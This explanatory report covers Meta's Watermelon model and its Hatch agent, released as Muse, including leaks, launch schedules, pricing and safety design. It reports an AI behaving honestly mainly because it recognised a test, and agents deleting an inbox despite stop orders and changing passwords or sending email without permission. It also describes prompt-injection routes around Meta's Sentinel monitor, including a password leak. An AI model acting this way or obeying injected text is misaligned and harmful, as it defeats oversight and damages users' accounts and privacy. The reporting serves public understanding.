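# Meta's Watermelon model and Hatch agent: the August 2026 launch plans and what came of them

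## Meta's AI models and agent before August 2026

Watermelon and Hatch were Meta's code names for a large AI model and a consumer agent. In August 2026, the technology news site The Information reported from internal documents that Meta planned to launch Hatch within weeks and Watermelon in October, according to The Next Web's *Meta plans to launch its OpenClaw rival within weeks* (2026). Both launched on schedule. Hatch came out on September 8 under the name Muse, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Watermelon came out on October 12 in two versions, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, according to Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026).

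Meta uses the name Muse for both its agent and its family of models. Below, "the Muse agent" means the consumer product, and names such as Muse Spark and Muse Wonder refer to models.

### Models, agents and the terms used to compare them

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text in reply to what it receives. If someone asks it to book a restaurant table, it can suggest restaurants or draft an email, but it only writes a reply and doesn't contact the restaurant.

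An AI agent is software that connects a model to tools such as a browser, an email account or a calendar. To book a restaurant table, for example, the software sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model outputs an action, such as opening a booking site. The software carries it out and sends the resulting page back to the model, which selects the next action. This loop repeats until the site confirms the booking or the agent needs the user's permission to enter a card number. The booking can fail because the model selects the wrong Friday, or because the agent can't access the calendar and books a table when the user already has dinner plans. It can also fail because of the booking service's rules. Axios reported at the Muse agent's launch that the booking service Resy has made it clear that it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents.

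A company can launch an agent on one model and move it to a stronger one months later, and the user may notice only that fewer bookings go wrong. *Meta wants Muse to keep up with ChatGPT and Gemini* (Keverenge, 2026) describes the Wonder models as a way to make an existing agent more capable. Hatch's launch in September therefore doesn't show that it ran on Watermelon.

Meta often gives its unreleased products fruit code names. According to The Decoder's *Meta preps "Mango" and "Avocado" AI models for 2026*, which drew on a Wall Street Journal report, Meta's AI chief Alexandr Wang told staff about a language model called Avocado and an image and video model called Mango, both planned for the first half of 2026. Avocado was released on schedule in April as Muse Spark. Meta's new AI unit released its first image and video models on July 7, a week late if they were Mango. DoNews' *Meta发布Muse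 Wonder系列AI模型，对标Anthropic与OpenAI* (2026) gives "watermelon" as the code name of the Wonder series, but it is a machine-written Chinese news brief and therefore weak evidence for the match.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. One for booking agents might include a hundred requests like the one above, to be carried out on copies of real websites. If an agent finds the restaurant and sets the right evening and number of guests but never presses "confirm", it scores fairly well under a rule that gives partial credit and zero under an all-or-nothing rule. The all-or-nothing score matters more to the user, who still has no table. OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of how well models operate a computer, uses both kinds of score. Meta's product page *Muse Spark 1.3* lists that model's scores as 66.9 for partial completion and 32.0 for full completion.

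Training compute is the total amount of calculation used to train a model. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. More compute usually produces a stronger model, but better methods can achieve the same strength with less, so comparing two models' compute is only a rough guide to which will perform better. A frontier model is one at or near the best performance available at the time. A model can soon lose this label without getting any worse, because competitors release better ones.

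### Llama 4 and the rebuilding of Meta's AI unit

Meta developed its current models after the failure of Llama 4, which it released in April 2025. Llama 4 was then the latest in a family of "open-weight" models, which anyone could download, modify and run on their own machines. Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, writes that Llama 4 was "widely panned as a dud".

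Two accusations about its test scores made things worse. The first was that Meta had obtained some published scores with unreleased versions of the model tuned for particular tasks, while the version most people got did worse. Meta later admitted this, according to Kahn. The second was that Meta had trained the model on the test questions. Weiss (2026) reports in *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* that a former Meta AI executive called this "simply not true". In the restaurant case, the first would be like demonstrating the booking agent with a model no customer will get, and the second would be like rehearsing it on the bookings in the test. Either would make the score a poor guide to how the agent handles Friday's booking. The practice Meta admitted is reason enough to want outside tests alongside its own figures for any later model.

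In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale AI, a start-up that supplies AI training data. As part of the deal, Scale's co-founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, then 28, became Meta's first chief AI officer. He took charge of a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and he and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, recruited researchers from rival companies. Kahn mentions reported pay packages in the hundreds of millions of dollars, including equity. Fortune (2025) reported that the unit's goal, as stated in a video Zuckerberg posted in July 2025, was to build "personal superintelligence for everyone".

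Wang was an unusual choice because he was a founder rather than a veteran researcher. Ars Technica's *Inside Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI* (2026), based on interviews with current and former employees and with associates of Wang, describes a first year of criticism over his lack of research experience, early research trouble and internal politics. Results were only starting to show, according to the article. In March 2026 Meta set up a separate applied AI group under Maher Saba, a vice president who reports to the chief technology officer rather than to Wang. Many observers thought Zuckerberg was hedging his bet on Wang.

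### Muse Spark, April to September 2026

The new unit's first model, Muse Spark, came out on April 8, 2026. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (2026) identifies it as Avocado and gives its development time as nine months. Unlike Llama, it was proprietary. People could use it through Meta's app and website but could not download it.

A Meta executive told Axios that Muse Spark set no new state of the art but was competitive at certain tasks. The published scores fit that description. On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, Muse Spark scored 89.5%, behind Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 94.3%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 92.8% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 92.7%. It beat all three on HealthBench Hard, a health benchmark. According to *Life After Llama*, it came fourth on the Intelligence Index, a composite of several benchmarks run by the independent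 tester Artificial Analysis. In *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), Meta acknowledged weaknesses in coding and "long-horizon agentic systems", meaning tasks with many steps in a row, both of which are abilities an agent needs.

The same launch post calls Muse Spark the first step on a "scaling ladder", in which Meta checks a training method on a smaller model before using far more compute on a larger one. As evidence that the method worked, Meta compared it with Llama 4 Maverick, its previous model. Researchers trained a series of small models, fitted a curve relating compute to performance, and estimated that the new method needs less than a tenth of the compute Llama 4 Maverick needed to reach the same level. Meta published this efficiency ratio but not Muse Spark's total compute. Later accounts give Watermelon's compute as a multiple of Avocado's, so they don't reveal Watermelon's total either.

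Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested a near-release version of Muse Spark and found the highest rate of "evaluation awareness" it had observed in any model. Muse Spark often identified a scenario as a test of its honesty and reasoned that it should behave honestly because it was being tested. This bears on how far safety tests of this model family can be trusted. Meta followed up and found initial evidence that the awareness may affect behaviour on a small subset of alignment tests, none of them related to hazardous capabilities, and decided that this was no reason to hold back the release.

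Three updates followed in five months, all meant to address the gaps from April. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* (2026), dated July 9, presents a model "built for agentic tasks". In one demonstration, similar to the restaurant case, the model is placing a food order for a dinner party when new information arrives, and it changes the order without the user stepping in. Outside developers could now build on the model through a paid interface, the Meta Model API. Weiss points out that Meta compared version 1.1 with older OpenAI and Anthropic models and left out the newest ones, which were still ahead on at least one coding leaderboard.

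Version 1.2, mainly a coding update, came out on August 5 together with Muse Code, Meta's coding agent. Meta trained the model and the agent together, according to the announcement quoted in *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2* (Willison, 2026).

Version 1.3 followed on September 2, six days before the Muse agent. In an interview for Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026), Wang called it "very competitive with frontier models" and tied its usability improvements to personal agents that work around the clock. On Meta's product page, version 1.3 scores 32.0 for fully completed computer tasks in OSWorld 2.0, up from 17.9 for version 1.2. Anthropic's Opus 5 scores 31.4 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol scores 27.3. Some of the improvement over version 1.2 may come from the settings, since Meta ran version 1.3 at the "max" reasoning level and version 1.2 at "xhigh".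 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026) reported that Artificial Analysis gave the max variant 62 points on the Intelligence Index, third behind two Claude models. At launch, only selected partners could use that variant because Meta was holding it back for more safety testing. Wang also told Axios that Meta had more powerful models in development and had "not yet had to pause" any work over safety.

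### OpenClaw, the model for Hatch

The idea for Hatch came from OpenClaw, a free, open-source agent that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published, under another name, in November 2025. OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer and relies on an outside model such as Claude or GPT. The user sends it a request in an ordinary chat app, such as booking a table for Friday, and it carries out the task through the user's browser, email and calendar. It became very popular among programmers early in 2026. Meta tried to buy it, according to Gizmodo's *Meta Reportedly Building OpenClaw-Like Agent Called ‘Hatch’*, and Steinberger joined OpenAI in February.

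OpenClaw is hard to set up. The user has to type commands into a terminal, choose a model, store passwords and decide what the agent may access. It can also be expensive, because every step of the loop is another paid call to a model. The Next Web mentions that Steinberger had a $1.3 million bill for one month of running agents at scale.

An agent with full access can also do damage. In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of safety and alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, posted screenshots of OpenClaw deleting Yue's entire inbox while Yue typed orders to stop. Attackers can exploit the same access through "prompt injection", planting text that the model mistakes for an instruction. For example, a restaurant's web page could contain a hidden instruction for visiting agents to forward their users' email.

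In May 2026 The Information reported that Meta was building "a consumer version" of OpenClaw under the name Hatch. The Next Web described its selling point as the packaging and Meta's own infrastructure. Users would not have to install the agent or keep a computer always on, and the agent, with access to their inbox and calendar, would run on Meta's machines.

### "Personal superintelligence"

Zuckerberg explained the reasoning behind a personal AI agent in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay dated August 10, 2026. In the essay, superintelligence means AI that exceeds human capacity, and personal superintelligence is an agent that knows its user's goals and works on them "24/7", across health, career, money, household and hobbies. Zuckerberg wrote that he already has one, which plans baking recipes for one of his daughters and orders the ingredients.

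Zuckerberg also makes a safety argument in the essay. He argues that people's values conflict, so no single superintelligence could be good to everyone, and that whoever controlled it would have too much power. He proposes giving everyone their own. In his example, courts would become unfair if one person had a superintelligent lawyer, but fairer than today if everybody had one. He concludes that "alignment" should mean that an agent shares its user's goals, within legal and safety limits, rather than its maker's values.

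The weakest step in Zuckerberg's argument is his next claim, that alignment to individuals' interests will have been solved once billions of people use and scrutinise such agents, because nobody would adopt an agent they could not trust. But people can only object to what they notice, and a diner whose agent favours restaurants that pay for the booking may be happy with the table without noticing the bias. The example is hypothetical but plausible, since Wang told Axios in September that Meta was exploring commerce revenue from the Muse agent, which carries no advertising.

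Some of the essay's commitments relate directly to Hatch and Watermelon. Meta would offer free versions to billions of people and sell extra compute through an auction. It would build a private mode in which even Meta could not see a user's information. Its board of directors would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release met them, adding a step before a finished model could launch.

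The reception was mixed at best. Sherry Turkle, who founded MIT's Initiative on Technology and Self, called it "a dystopian view of a human future" in an interview for *Zuckerberg’s vision for an AI assistant is far more intimate than ChatGPT* (Osmonbekov, 2026). She objected that the agent takes over things people enjoy doing, such as baking with a child. Osmonbekov also notes that Zuckerberg had made nearly the same pitch in a newspaper on July 28, two days before Meta reported that its free cash flow had fallen 91%, to $784 million. A company in that position has a commercial reason to want a paid agent soon. The essay gave no launch date and mentioned neither Hatch nor Watermelon.

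## What leaked documents and staff meetings said

In late August 2026 Meta had still not confirmed that Hatch existed, as Channel Insider's *Meta Readies Hatch AI Agent With a Possible $200 Premium Tier* (2026) noted. Nearly everything outsiders knew about Hatch and Watermelon came from employees who talked to reporters or showed them internal documents. The Information, Business Insider, Reuters and WIRED did most of this reporting, and many other sites repeated it.

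A leaked recording of a meeting proves what an executive told staff, but a leaked planning document shows only what some people at the company intended when they wrote it. Meta could change a date in such a document without telling anyone, and it would not break a public promise if it missed that date.

### First reports on Hatch, May and June 2026

Jyoti Mann of The Information broke the story of Hatch on May 5, citing people familiar with the project. One of them said Meta was training the agent and aimed to test it internally by the end of June, the earliest known target date for the project. The Information also reported that Meta might change the name at launch.

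The same person said that, to train the agent, Meta had built simulations of real websites, including the delivery service DoorDash, the craft marketplace Etsy, Reddit, Yelp and Microsoft's Outlook email, and could test the agent on them. The agent can place mistaken orders in a simulation without anyone being charged. Meta needs no deal with DoorDash to do this, so the list is not a list of partners. Later coverage made it look like one. By late August The Next Web, relying on a site called RuntimeWire, was listing DoorDash, Etsy, Reddit and Outlook as services that Meta had trained the agent to reach.

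Digital Today, a South Korean news site, relayed more of the May report. Meta was trying to improve the agent's memory across conversations, the amount of information it could handle at once, and its ability to decide when to act without waiting for instructions. During development, Hatch relied on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Meta expected to switch to Muse Spark for the launch, so the plan in May did not depend on Watermelon.

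Two days later, TestingCatalog, a site that looks for unreleased features in software, reported traces of Hatch in the code of Meta's products. According to its article *Meta prepares Hatch Agent under waitlist and social media skills* (2026), the traces pointed to a launch behind a waitlist and to tasks such as generating images and video. This evidence did not depend on anyone's word, but companies sometimes write code for features and then drop them, so it could not show that Hatch would be released.

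On June 3 Mann reported that Meta was considering a price for Hatch of up to $200 a month, which The Information called "an ambitious target". PYMNTS's *Meta Eyes $200-Per-Month Price Tag for Hatch AI Agent* says the report drew on internal documents and one unnamed person. The Information had also seen images of test versions, in which Hatch wrote small software tools and sent emails for the user.

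The documents described a free version and a subscription called Hatch Plus with usage limits five to ten times higher, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Hatch AI agent could cost up to $200 a month*. Meta also intended to use Hatch in new smart glasses and in an AI pendant that it would start testing internally in spring 2027. The Decoder also reported that Meta was planning a broader US launch of Hatch in July, which The Next Web's August article does not mention.

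### The town hall of July 2

Business Insider reported that Alexandr Wang told employees at an internal town hall on July 2, 2026, that Watermelon had caught up with GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's flagship model. "Watermelon, our next model after Avocado, is currently in training," Wang said, adding that it "uses an order of magnitude more compute than Avocado". *Meta AI chief says ‘Watermelon’ model has caught up to GPT-5.5* (Sunil, 2026) attributes the quotations to a person familiar with the matter. Wang based the comparison on benchmarks but did not specify them, according to The Decoder's *Meta's AI agent push is moving slower than Zuckerberg planned*.

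The missing benchmarks weaken the claim more than the unnamed source does. Muse Spark's scores in April were so mixed that an executive could have described it as ahead of its rivals or behind them by choosing the benchmark. "Caught up" could likewise mean that Watermelon tied its rivals across a wide range of tests, or only on the few where it did best.

Watermelon was also still unfinished when Wang spoke. The Information later reported on a leaked memo from Maher Saba, the head of Meta's applied AI group, who had asked engineers across the company to write at least one code change a week with Meta's in-house coding agent, MetaCode. He encouraged them to fix the model's mistakes and submit the corrections. Saba credited this feedback with improving Muse Spark 1.1 and said that Meta would use the same corrections to post-train Watermelon. Post-training is the stage after the main training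 run, in which developers refine a model's behaviour and its skill at particular tasks.

The article on Saba's memo describes Muse Spark 1.1 as the latest version, so it was probably published between July 9 and August 5. At least some of Watermelon's post-training therefore came after the town hall. Wang was comparing GPT-5.5 with an early version of the model that Meta released in October, and that version's coding in particular could still improve.

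GPT-5.5 dated from April, and by the time of the town hall OpenAI had already introduced GPT-5.6, although it limited the rollout after requests from the Trump administration, as Sunil mentions. If Wang was right, Watermelon had matched a model that was two to three months old and would be about six months old when Watermelon came out. Nobody outside Meta could check the claim before its release.

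Mark Zuckerberg was gloomier at the same meeting. The evidence for his remarks is firmer, because Reuters heard a recording. In *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI agent tech progressing slower than expected*, Paul and Rozen quote him as telling staff that agent development over at least the previous four months "hasn't really accelerated in the way that we expected". A Meta spokesperson declined to comment.

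Zuckerberg made the remark while explaining a restructuring, which suggests he was not admitting that Hatch was late. In May Meta had laid off about 10% of its workforce and moved roughly 7,000 people to AI teams, partly because it expected AI to make the remaining staff more efficient. When executives planned this in January and February, he said, they were "super optimistic" about tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code. Wang wrote on X afterwards that Zuckerberg had meant the progress of the whole industry, not Meta's own. Wang had an obvious interest in that reading, though it fits the remark about Claude Code. He also had a reason to sound upbeat about Watermelon to employees who had just been through mass layoffs.

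By the next day, accounts of the meeting already contained errors. Sunil's article said Zuckerberg had discussed the layoffs "in an interview with Reuters", but Reuters had listened to a recording of him talking to his own staff.

### What ten times the compute could mean

"An order of magnitude" is roughly a factor of ten. Wang's remark does not include any improvement in training methods. Researchers account for such improvements with "effective compute", which is the actual compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. This is how much compute the older methods would have needed to reach the same level of performance.

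Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Avocado and Watermelon came out six months apart, in April and October. Because such gains compound, half a year's gain is the square root of six:

√6 ≈ 2.45, and 10 × 2.45 ≈ 24

On these figures, Meta would have needed about 24 times Avocado's compute to produce Watermelon with Avocado's methods. This is an illustration, not an estimate of what Meta did, and it rests on four assumptions:

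- Wang's "order of magnitude" meant exactly ten.
- Meta's methods improved at the rate that Ho and colleagues estimated.
- Watermelon benefited from a full six months of improvement.
- The gain in efficiency stays the same when a training run is ten times larger.

The assumption of six months of gains is doubtful, because Watermelon was already in training by July 2 and developers fix many choices before a large run begins. Three months of gains would lower the result to about 16. If Wang was rounding up from a factor of five, six months of gains would give about 12.

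Meta may also have improved faster than estimated. A tenfold yearly gain, like the one it reported between Llama 4 Maverick and Muse Spark, would raise the result to about 32. But Maverick had a poor reputation, and catching up is usually easier than improving on a method that already works well.

None of these figures converts directly into test results. On GPQA Diamond, for example, Muse Spark was already within 10.5 points of a perfect score, so a later model could gain no more than that, however much compute Meta added.

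### The August report on both schedules

Mann published both schedules on August 24 in The Information's *Meta Plans to Launch ‘Hatch’ AI Agent Platform in Coming Weeks*. The article is behind a paywall, but its public summary includes both. According to internal documents The Information had reviewed, Meta planned to launch Hatch "as soon as the next several weeks" and was "targeting October" for Watermelon. Neither phrase commits Meta to a launch date, since the first gives only the earliest timing for Hatch and October was a target.

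Within a day other outlets had turned "the next several weeks" into calendar dates. The News International's *Meta's new Hatch AI agent* (2026) put Hatch's arrival "as early as September". Channel Insider wrote "as soon as late August or early September" and credited "reports citing internal documents", so its account was at least two steps removed from the documents. Neither wording appears in The Information's summary. The outlets may have taken the dates from the subscriber-only part of the article or counted forward from August 24. The launch came 15 days after the report, which fits all three versions.

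The Next Web also reported that Meta was building a feature for WhatsApp, its messaging app, that would let people connect to and chat with AI agents from other companies. A limited rollout could begin that week. The report was third-hand, since it reached The Next Web through RuntimeWire, but the topic tags on The Information's page include WhatsApp, so the original article probably covered the subject. The feature was separate from Hatch, which was Meta's own agent for tasks such as booking a table. The WhatsApp feature would let other companies' agents do such tasks through Meta's chat window.

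RuntimeWire had also described early prototypes of Hatch with a dashboard of tools the agent had built for its user, such as a fitness tracker or a travel itinerary. According to The Next Web, The Information could not determine whether Watermelon would join the Muse family or be released under its own name.

The price of $199.99 a month in The Next Web's and Channel Insider's headlines dated from June. Meta had considered it for the top subscription but in August had still not settled on a price. The Next Web noted that this was 25 times the $7.99 a month Meta charged for its chatbot. It also said Meta had a reason to set a high price, because advertising had supplied about 98% of its revenue in the second quarter and income from a paid agent could grow with the computing power its users consumed.

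Jeremiah Dillon, a product marketer at the software company Confluent, wrote on X that the market for a consumer OpenClaw at $199.99 a month was "exactly zero". He then suggested that the figure might instead be what an average user was costing Meta in fees for Anthropic's Opus model. This was a guess, but a plausible one, because Meta had been developing the agent on Claude and agents call their model at every step. OpenAI and Anthropic already charged $200 a month for their premium plans, which weakens his first remark, but they also had many existing customers for their agents and coding tools, which Meta lacked.

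The News International, Channel Insider and The Next Web all got the two schedules, directly or indirectly, from Mann's article, so their reports did not make the October date any more likely to be right. Outside reporting on Hatch had more sources. There was the code that TestingCatalog had found, and three employees told WIRED that their use of AI tools kept surging as Meta's workers began testing Hatch. Watermelon's October date rested solely on documents that one news organisation had seen, until Meta confirmed it by releasing the model.

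### Business Insider's memo on Hatch

On August 27 Hugh Langley of Business Insider reported on an internal memo about what Hatch could do. Meta told staff in the memo that the agent had its own computer, a virtual workspace where it could continue a task after the user closed the app. The memo's examples were filling in forms, buying things and doing in-depth research, according to Shopifreaks' *Meta is testing Hatch with employees* (2026). Hatch could connect to email, a calendar and apps such as Spotify, Instagram and the restaurant-booking service OpenTable, and it would ask before doing anything sensitive. Users would name their agent and choose how it talked and what it paid attention to.

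Much would depend on which steps count as sensitive. For example, if booking a table doesn't count, a user who has closed the app may not learn that the booking is for the wrong Friday until the confirmation arrives.

The apps in the memo are not the ones on RuntimeWire's list, and Meta had confirmed neither list when The Next Web compared them. The lists don't necessarily conflict, because DoorDash and Etsy were among the sites Meta had simulated for training in the spring, while the memo described connections employees could use in the summer. The memo is the better guide to what Hatch offered shortly before its launch because it is later and closer to the product.

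The leaked material is weak evidence of how well Hatch worked. Crowdfund Insider's *Meta Trials Consumer AI Agent for Everyday Online Tasks* retells the experience of a product manager whose agent, named Veda, helped to find a dog sitter, buy a Father's Day present and adjust sleep routines. Such stories show what Meta hoped people would do with Hatch, but they do not include how often it made mistakes or gave up. The claim that Hatch retained more context than typical models was Meta's own description, addressed to employees who were being given the chance to try it.

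### Whether the August dates were already a delay

According to the memo, Meta opened the Hatch test to employees outside its superintelligence lab in July. Some people were probably using Hatch before then. Father's Day in the United States fell on June 21, so if the product manager was buying for the American holiday, Veda was running by that date and Meta had met its goal of internal testing by the end of June.

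| Reported | Source of the date | Target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 5 | A person familiar with Hatch, in The Information | Internal testing of Hatch by the end of June | Probably met |
| June 3 | The Information's June report, in The Decoder | Broader US launch of Hatch in July | Missed; launched September 8 |
| August 24 | Internal documents, in The Information | Hatch as soon as "the next several weeks" | Met on September 8 |
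| August 24 | Internal documents, in The Information | Watermelon in October | Met on October 12 |

Meta had planned to release Hatch to the public in July, but that month it was still expanding the test among its own staff. The September launch was five and a half to ten weeks late, depending on which day in July Meta had intended, though it was on time under the plan reported in August. None of the reports explains the delay. Zuckerberg complained about slow progress in agents around the time of the delay, but he did not connect this to Hatch in the remarks that Reuters published.

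No earlier target for Watermelon has surfaced. Wang gave no release date in his reported remarks at the town hall. Zuckerberg told staff that he expected more significant benefits from Meta's AI investments within three to six months, a period beginning in October, but he was speaking of the investments as a whole. October may have been the original plan or the result of an earlier postponement.

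The October target was only five to ten weeks away when it leaked, and Meta had been training the model since early July or before. But Meta had missed a similarly close target for Hatch, whose July launch was only four to eight weeks away when The Information reported on the agent on June 3.

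## Hatch's release as the Muse agent in September 2026

Meta released Hatch to the public on Tuesday, September 8, 2026, under the name Muse. The launch announcement, Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), does not mention the name Hatch. Tarek Sheasha, a vice president at Meta Superintelligence Labs, explains that Hatch is "our internal name for Muse in the codebase" in a footnote to *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (2026), a technical article from the same day.

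Meta also left the old name in the addresses of the article's images, which contain "our-approach-with-hatch", while the article's own address has "our-approach-with-muse". Meta probably prepared the article under the working name and renamed it before publication.

Press reports from August also suggest that the Muse agent is Hatch. Crowdfund Insider wrote that Hatch was a working name and that Meta expected to use a different brand. The released agent closely matches the memo that Business Insider described.

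### The launch date

The launch came at the early end of the "several weeks" given in the August report. An October launch would also have fit that wording, so the timing is only weak evidence that Meta keeps to its schedules. Press estimates were no more precise just before the launch. On September 6, two days beforehand, Shopifreaks' *Meta's internal testing of its unreleased Hatch AI agent* (2026) still put Hatch's release "in the coming weeks".

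Some people may have got the agent after September 8. Meta wrote that Muse "is rolling out", which often means that a company gives access in batches, and it did not say when the rollout would finish.

Sheasha also says that people at Meta had been working on the agent and using it themselves since early 2026, which was not in the leaks. The target of internal testing by the end of June, which The Information reported in May, therefore probably referred to a test among a wider group of staff.

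### What Meta released, and at what price

The agent is for people aged 18 and over and was available only in the United States at launch, according to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026), an Associated Press report. People can use it through an iOS or Android app, on the website muse.ai, or by messaging it in WhatsApp, which SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026) describes as an alternative to the app.

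The agent has a free version and two subscriptions, at $20 and $100 a month. The table compares the release with what the press had reported from leaks and Meta's code.

| | Reports before the launch | Release on September 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest price | Up to $199.99 a month under consideration | $100 a month |
| Plans | Free version and a subscription called Hatch Plus | Free version and two subscriptions |
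| Access | Signs of a waitlist in Meta's code | Rollout to US adults; no waitlist in the announcement |
| WhatsApp | A feature for chatting with other companies' agents | Meta's own agent in WhatsApp; nothing on other companies' agents |
| Smart glasses | Planned | "Coming soon" |
| Model | Muse Spark, according to the plan in May | Muse Spark, according to the announcement |

The price changed most, with Meta's top plan costing half what the company had considered and half what OpenAI and Anthropic were charging for their premium plans. Alexandr Wang told Axios that the free version should be enough for "the vast majority of users" and that subscriptions help cover heavy users' computing costs. Neither Axios nor Meta's announcement gives the three plans' usage limits, so it is unclear how much use a subscriber gets for $20. The price apparently hadn't changed by November 21, when the blogger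 hrbrmstr (2026), in *Nothing To Be A-Muse-d About*, put heavy use at around $20 a month.

No source explains why Meta dropped the higher price. One possible reason is that Meta no longer had to pay Anthropic for every step, as it had while developing the agent on Claude.

The WhatsApp feature for other companies' agents is the only part of the August reports missing from the launch. Meta may still have gone ahead with it, since the reports described a limited rollout, which Meta could do without an announcement.

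Early prototypes had a dashboard of small tools that the agent had built for its user. Meta's announcement describes only a chat that works like messaging another person. Sheasha writes that the agent builds its own tools and can run code it has written, so it kept the ability that the dashboard relied on.

### How the agent carries out a task

A user gives the Muse agent a goal in ordinary words, from sending an email to setting up a business. The agent helps turn the goal into a plan, then works through it on a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software. Each user gets a separate virtual machine in Meta's cloud, with its own browser and storage, closed off from other machines on the same server.

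The booking of a restaurant table for Friday would go roughly like this:

1. The user asks for a table for four on Friday evening, in the app or in WhatsApp.
2. The agent's software on the virtual machine sends the request to the model, together with details it has saved from earlier chats, such as a friend's nut allergy. The model returns a plan.
3. The agent looks at the user's calendar to check that Friday is free.
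4. It opens a restaurant's website in the browser on the virtual machine and fills in the booking form. The user can watch the browser.
5. A separate program, the Sentinel, checks what the agent is trying to do on the internet. It can allow an action, block it or ask the user.
6. If the restaurant wants a deposit, the agent asks the user before paying.
7. The agent reports back, and the user can look up what it did in a log.

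If the restaurant is full, the agent could check the site every hour for a cancellation. Sheasha mentions scheduled jobs like this and "subagents", which are extra copies of the agent that work on parts of a task at the same time. One could search for restaurants while another checks the calendar.

The agent reaches the calendar through a connector, a direct link to a service's own software interface, and the restaurant through a browser. Meta worked with the provider of each service on its initial connectors, which cover email, other outside services and Meta's own Instagram and Facebook. Users can also connect a bank account through Plaid, a company that links banks to apps, according to hrbrmstr. The agent can use the browser on almost any website without an agreement with the owner, but the owner may not want it there, as Resy's threat to delete accounts shows.

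The agent can pay through Link, a checkout service from the payments company Stripe. Link creates a single-use card number, so the restaurant never gets the real one. Meta also advertises Link's purchase protections, which include cover for lost or damaged items and free returns. These are mostly useful for goods, so a diner who lost a deposit because the agent booked the wrong Friday would probably have to argue with the restaurant.

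It is less clear whether the agent would ask before making a booking that requires no deposit. Meta's two examples of sensitive actions are sending an email and making a purchase, and such a booking is neither. Executives told Axios that the agent can go ahead with lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorised. Their reason was that people who have to approve every small action start approving without reading, so the approvals no longer protect them.

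### Meta's safety and privacy design

Sheasha acknowledges that the agent "can and will still make mistakes" and that attackers will sometimes reach it through the text it reads. Meta therefore assumed that the agent may be under attack and designed the system to limit the damage.

Each virtual machine has two parts. The agent works in a closed-off part with the user's files and the tools it needs. The other part holds the user's passwords, the programs that look for attacks and the Sentinel. The agent has administrator rights only inside its own part. If the separation works as Meta intends, the agent can't switch off the Sentinel or change its rules. It also can't see stored passwords, so the system enters them when the agent needs to log in somewhere.

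This is meant to guard against attacks such as prompt injection. Suppose a restaurant's web page contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's email. A separate set of models inspects the main model's inputs and outputs, and may recognise the trick. If they miss it and the agent tries to send the email, the Sentinel should stop it and ask the user. The attack then succeeds only if the user approves the message without looking, or has already allowed the agent to send that kind of email.

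An attacker could also avoid email by using the hidden text to instruct the agent to copy a private message into the "special requests" box of a booking form. The Sentinel would then have to distinguish this form from the thousands of harmless ones that agents fill in, which is much harder than detecting an outgoing email.

Users can reduce the risk by limiting the agent's permissions. They can let it read their email but not send any, or restrict a permission to one service, one transaction or a set period. These limits help most if people set them before something goes wrong, but Meta intends the agent for people with no technical experience.

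All this is Meta's own description of its system, but outsiders can test it through a bug bounty, which pays people for reporting security flaws. Meta had run the programme privately and opened it to everyone on launch day, with rewards of up to $300,000. A hidden-text attack that affects a single user can earn up to $130,000.

The privacy promises depend more on trust. Meta says its advertising systems do not receive users' conversations with the agent or the data on their virtual machines. It can use people's interactions to train its AI models unless they opt out in the settings. Some data has to leave the virtual machine because the model runs elsewhere.

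Constantin (2026), in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates*, points out that the advertising promise is a policy rather than a property of the system, so Meta could change it and users cannot check that the company is following it. The planned remedy is Muse Confidential VM, which encrypts the whole virtual machine with a key that only the user holds. It corresponds to the private mode in Mark Zuckerberg's August essay and was one of the agent's main privacy commitments, but it was not ready at launch. Meta said then that it would introduce this version before the end of the year.

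### The safety work before the launch

A few days before the launch, Jyoti Mann described Meta's attempts to make the agent safe in The Information's *Inside Meta’s Efforts to Ensure Its Upcoming ‘Hatch’ AI Agent Won’t Go Rogue*. Shopifreaks retells the incidents that employees had recorded while testing Hatch:

- It changed the password of an employee's health-tracking account without permission.
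- It sent an email that the user had told it to show them first.
- It moved a tester's Chase Travel points to an account with the hotel chain Hyatt when it should have booked a hotel.
- It directed another tester to a scam website.

Moxie Marlinspike, who created the encrypted messaging app Signal, was also testing the agent and got it to reveal a password just by emailing the account it could read.

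A person familiar with the work said that all of these incidents happened before Meta added its current safety layer, which makes the agent stop for approval before it sends email, opens a browser or connects to a network. Even if that is true, the new layer would have worked better against some incidents than others. It would have been most effective against the unapproved email. The password change and the transfer of points are neither emails nor ordinary purchases, so whether it stopped them would depend largely on whether the Sentinel treats them as sensitive. Asking for approval does little against the scam site, because a user who trusts the agent's suggestion will approve it. Hiding stored passwords from the agent also doesn't help if a password is in an old email that the agent can read.

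The unnamed person's description is also stricter than the one Meta gave at the launch. If the agent had to ask every time it opened a browser, it could hardly book anything while its user was asleep. Either the description left out that users can give permission in advance, or Meta relaxed the rule. The incidents show that the agent could misbehave in quite different ways, but they are anecdotes without a count of successful tasks, so they can't establish how often it did. After the launch, users also reported spending they hadn't requested.

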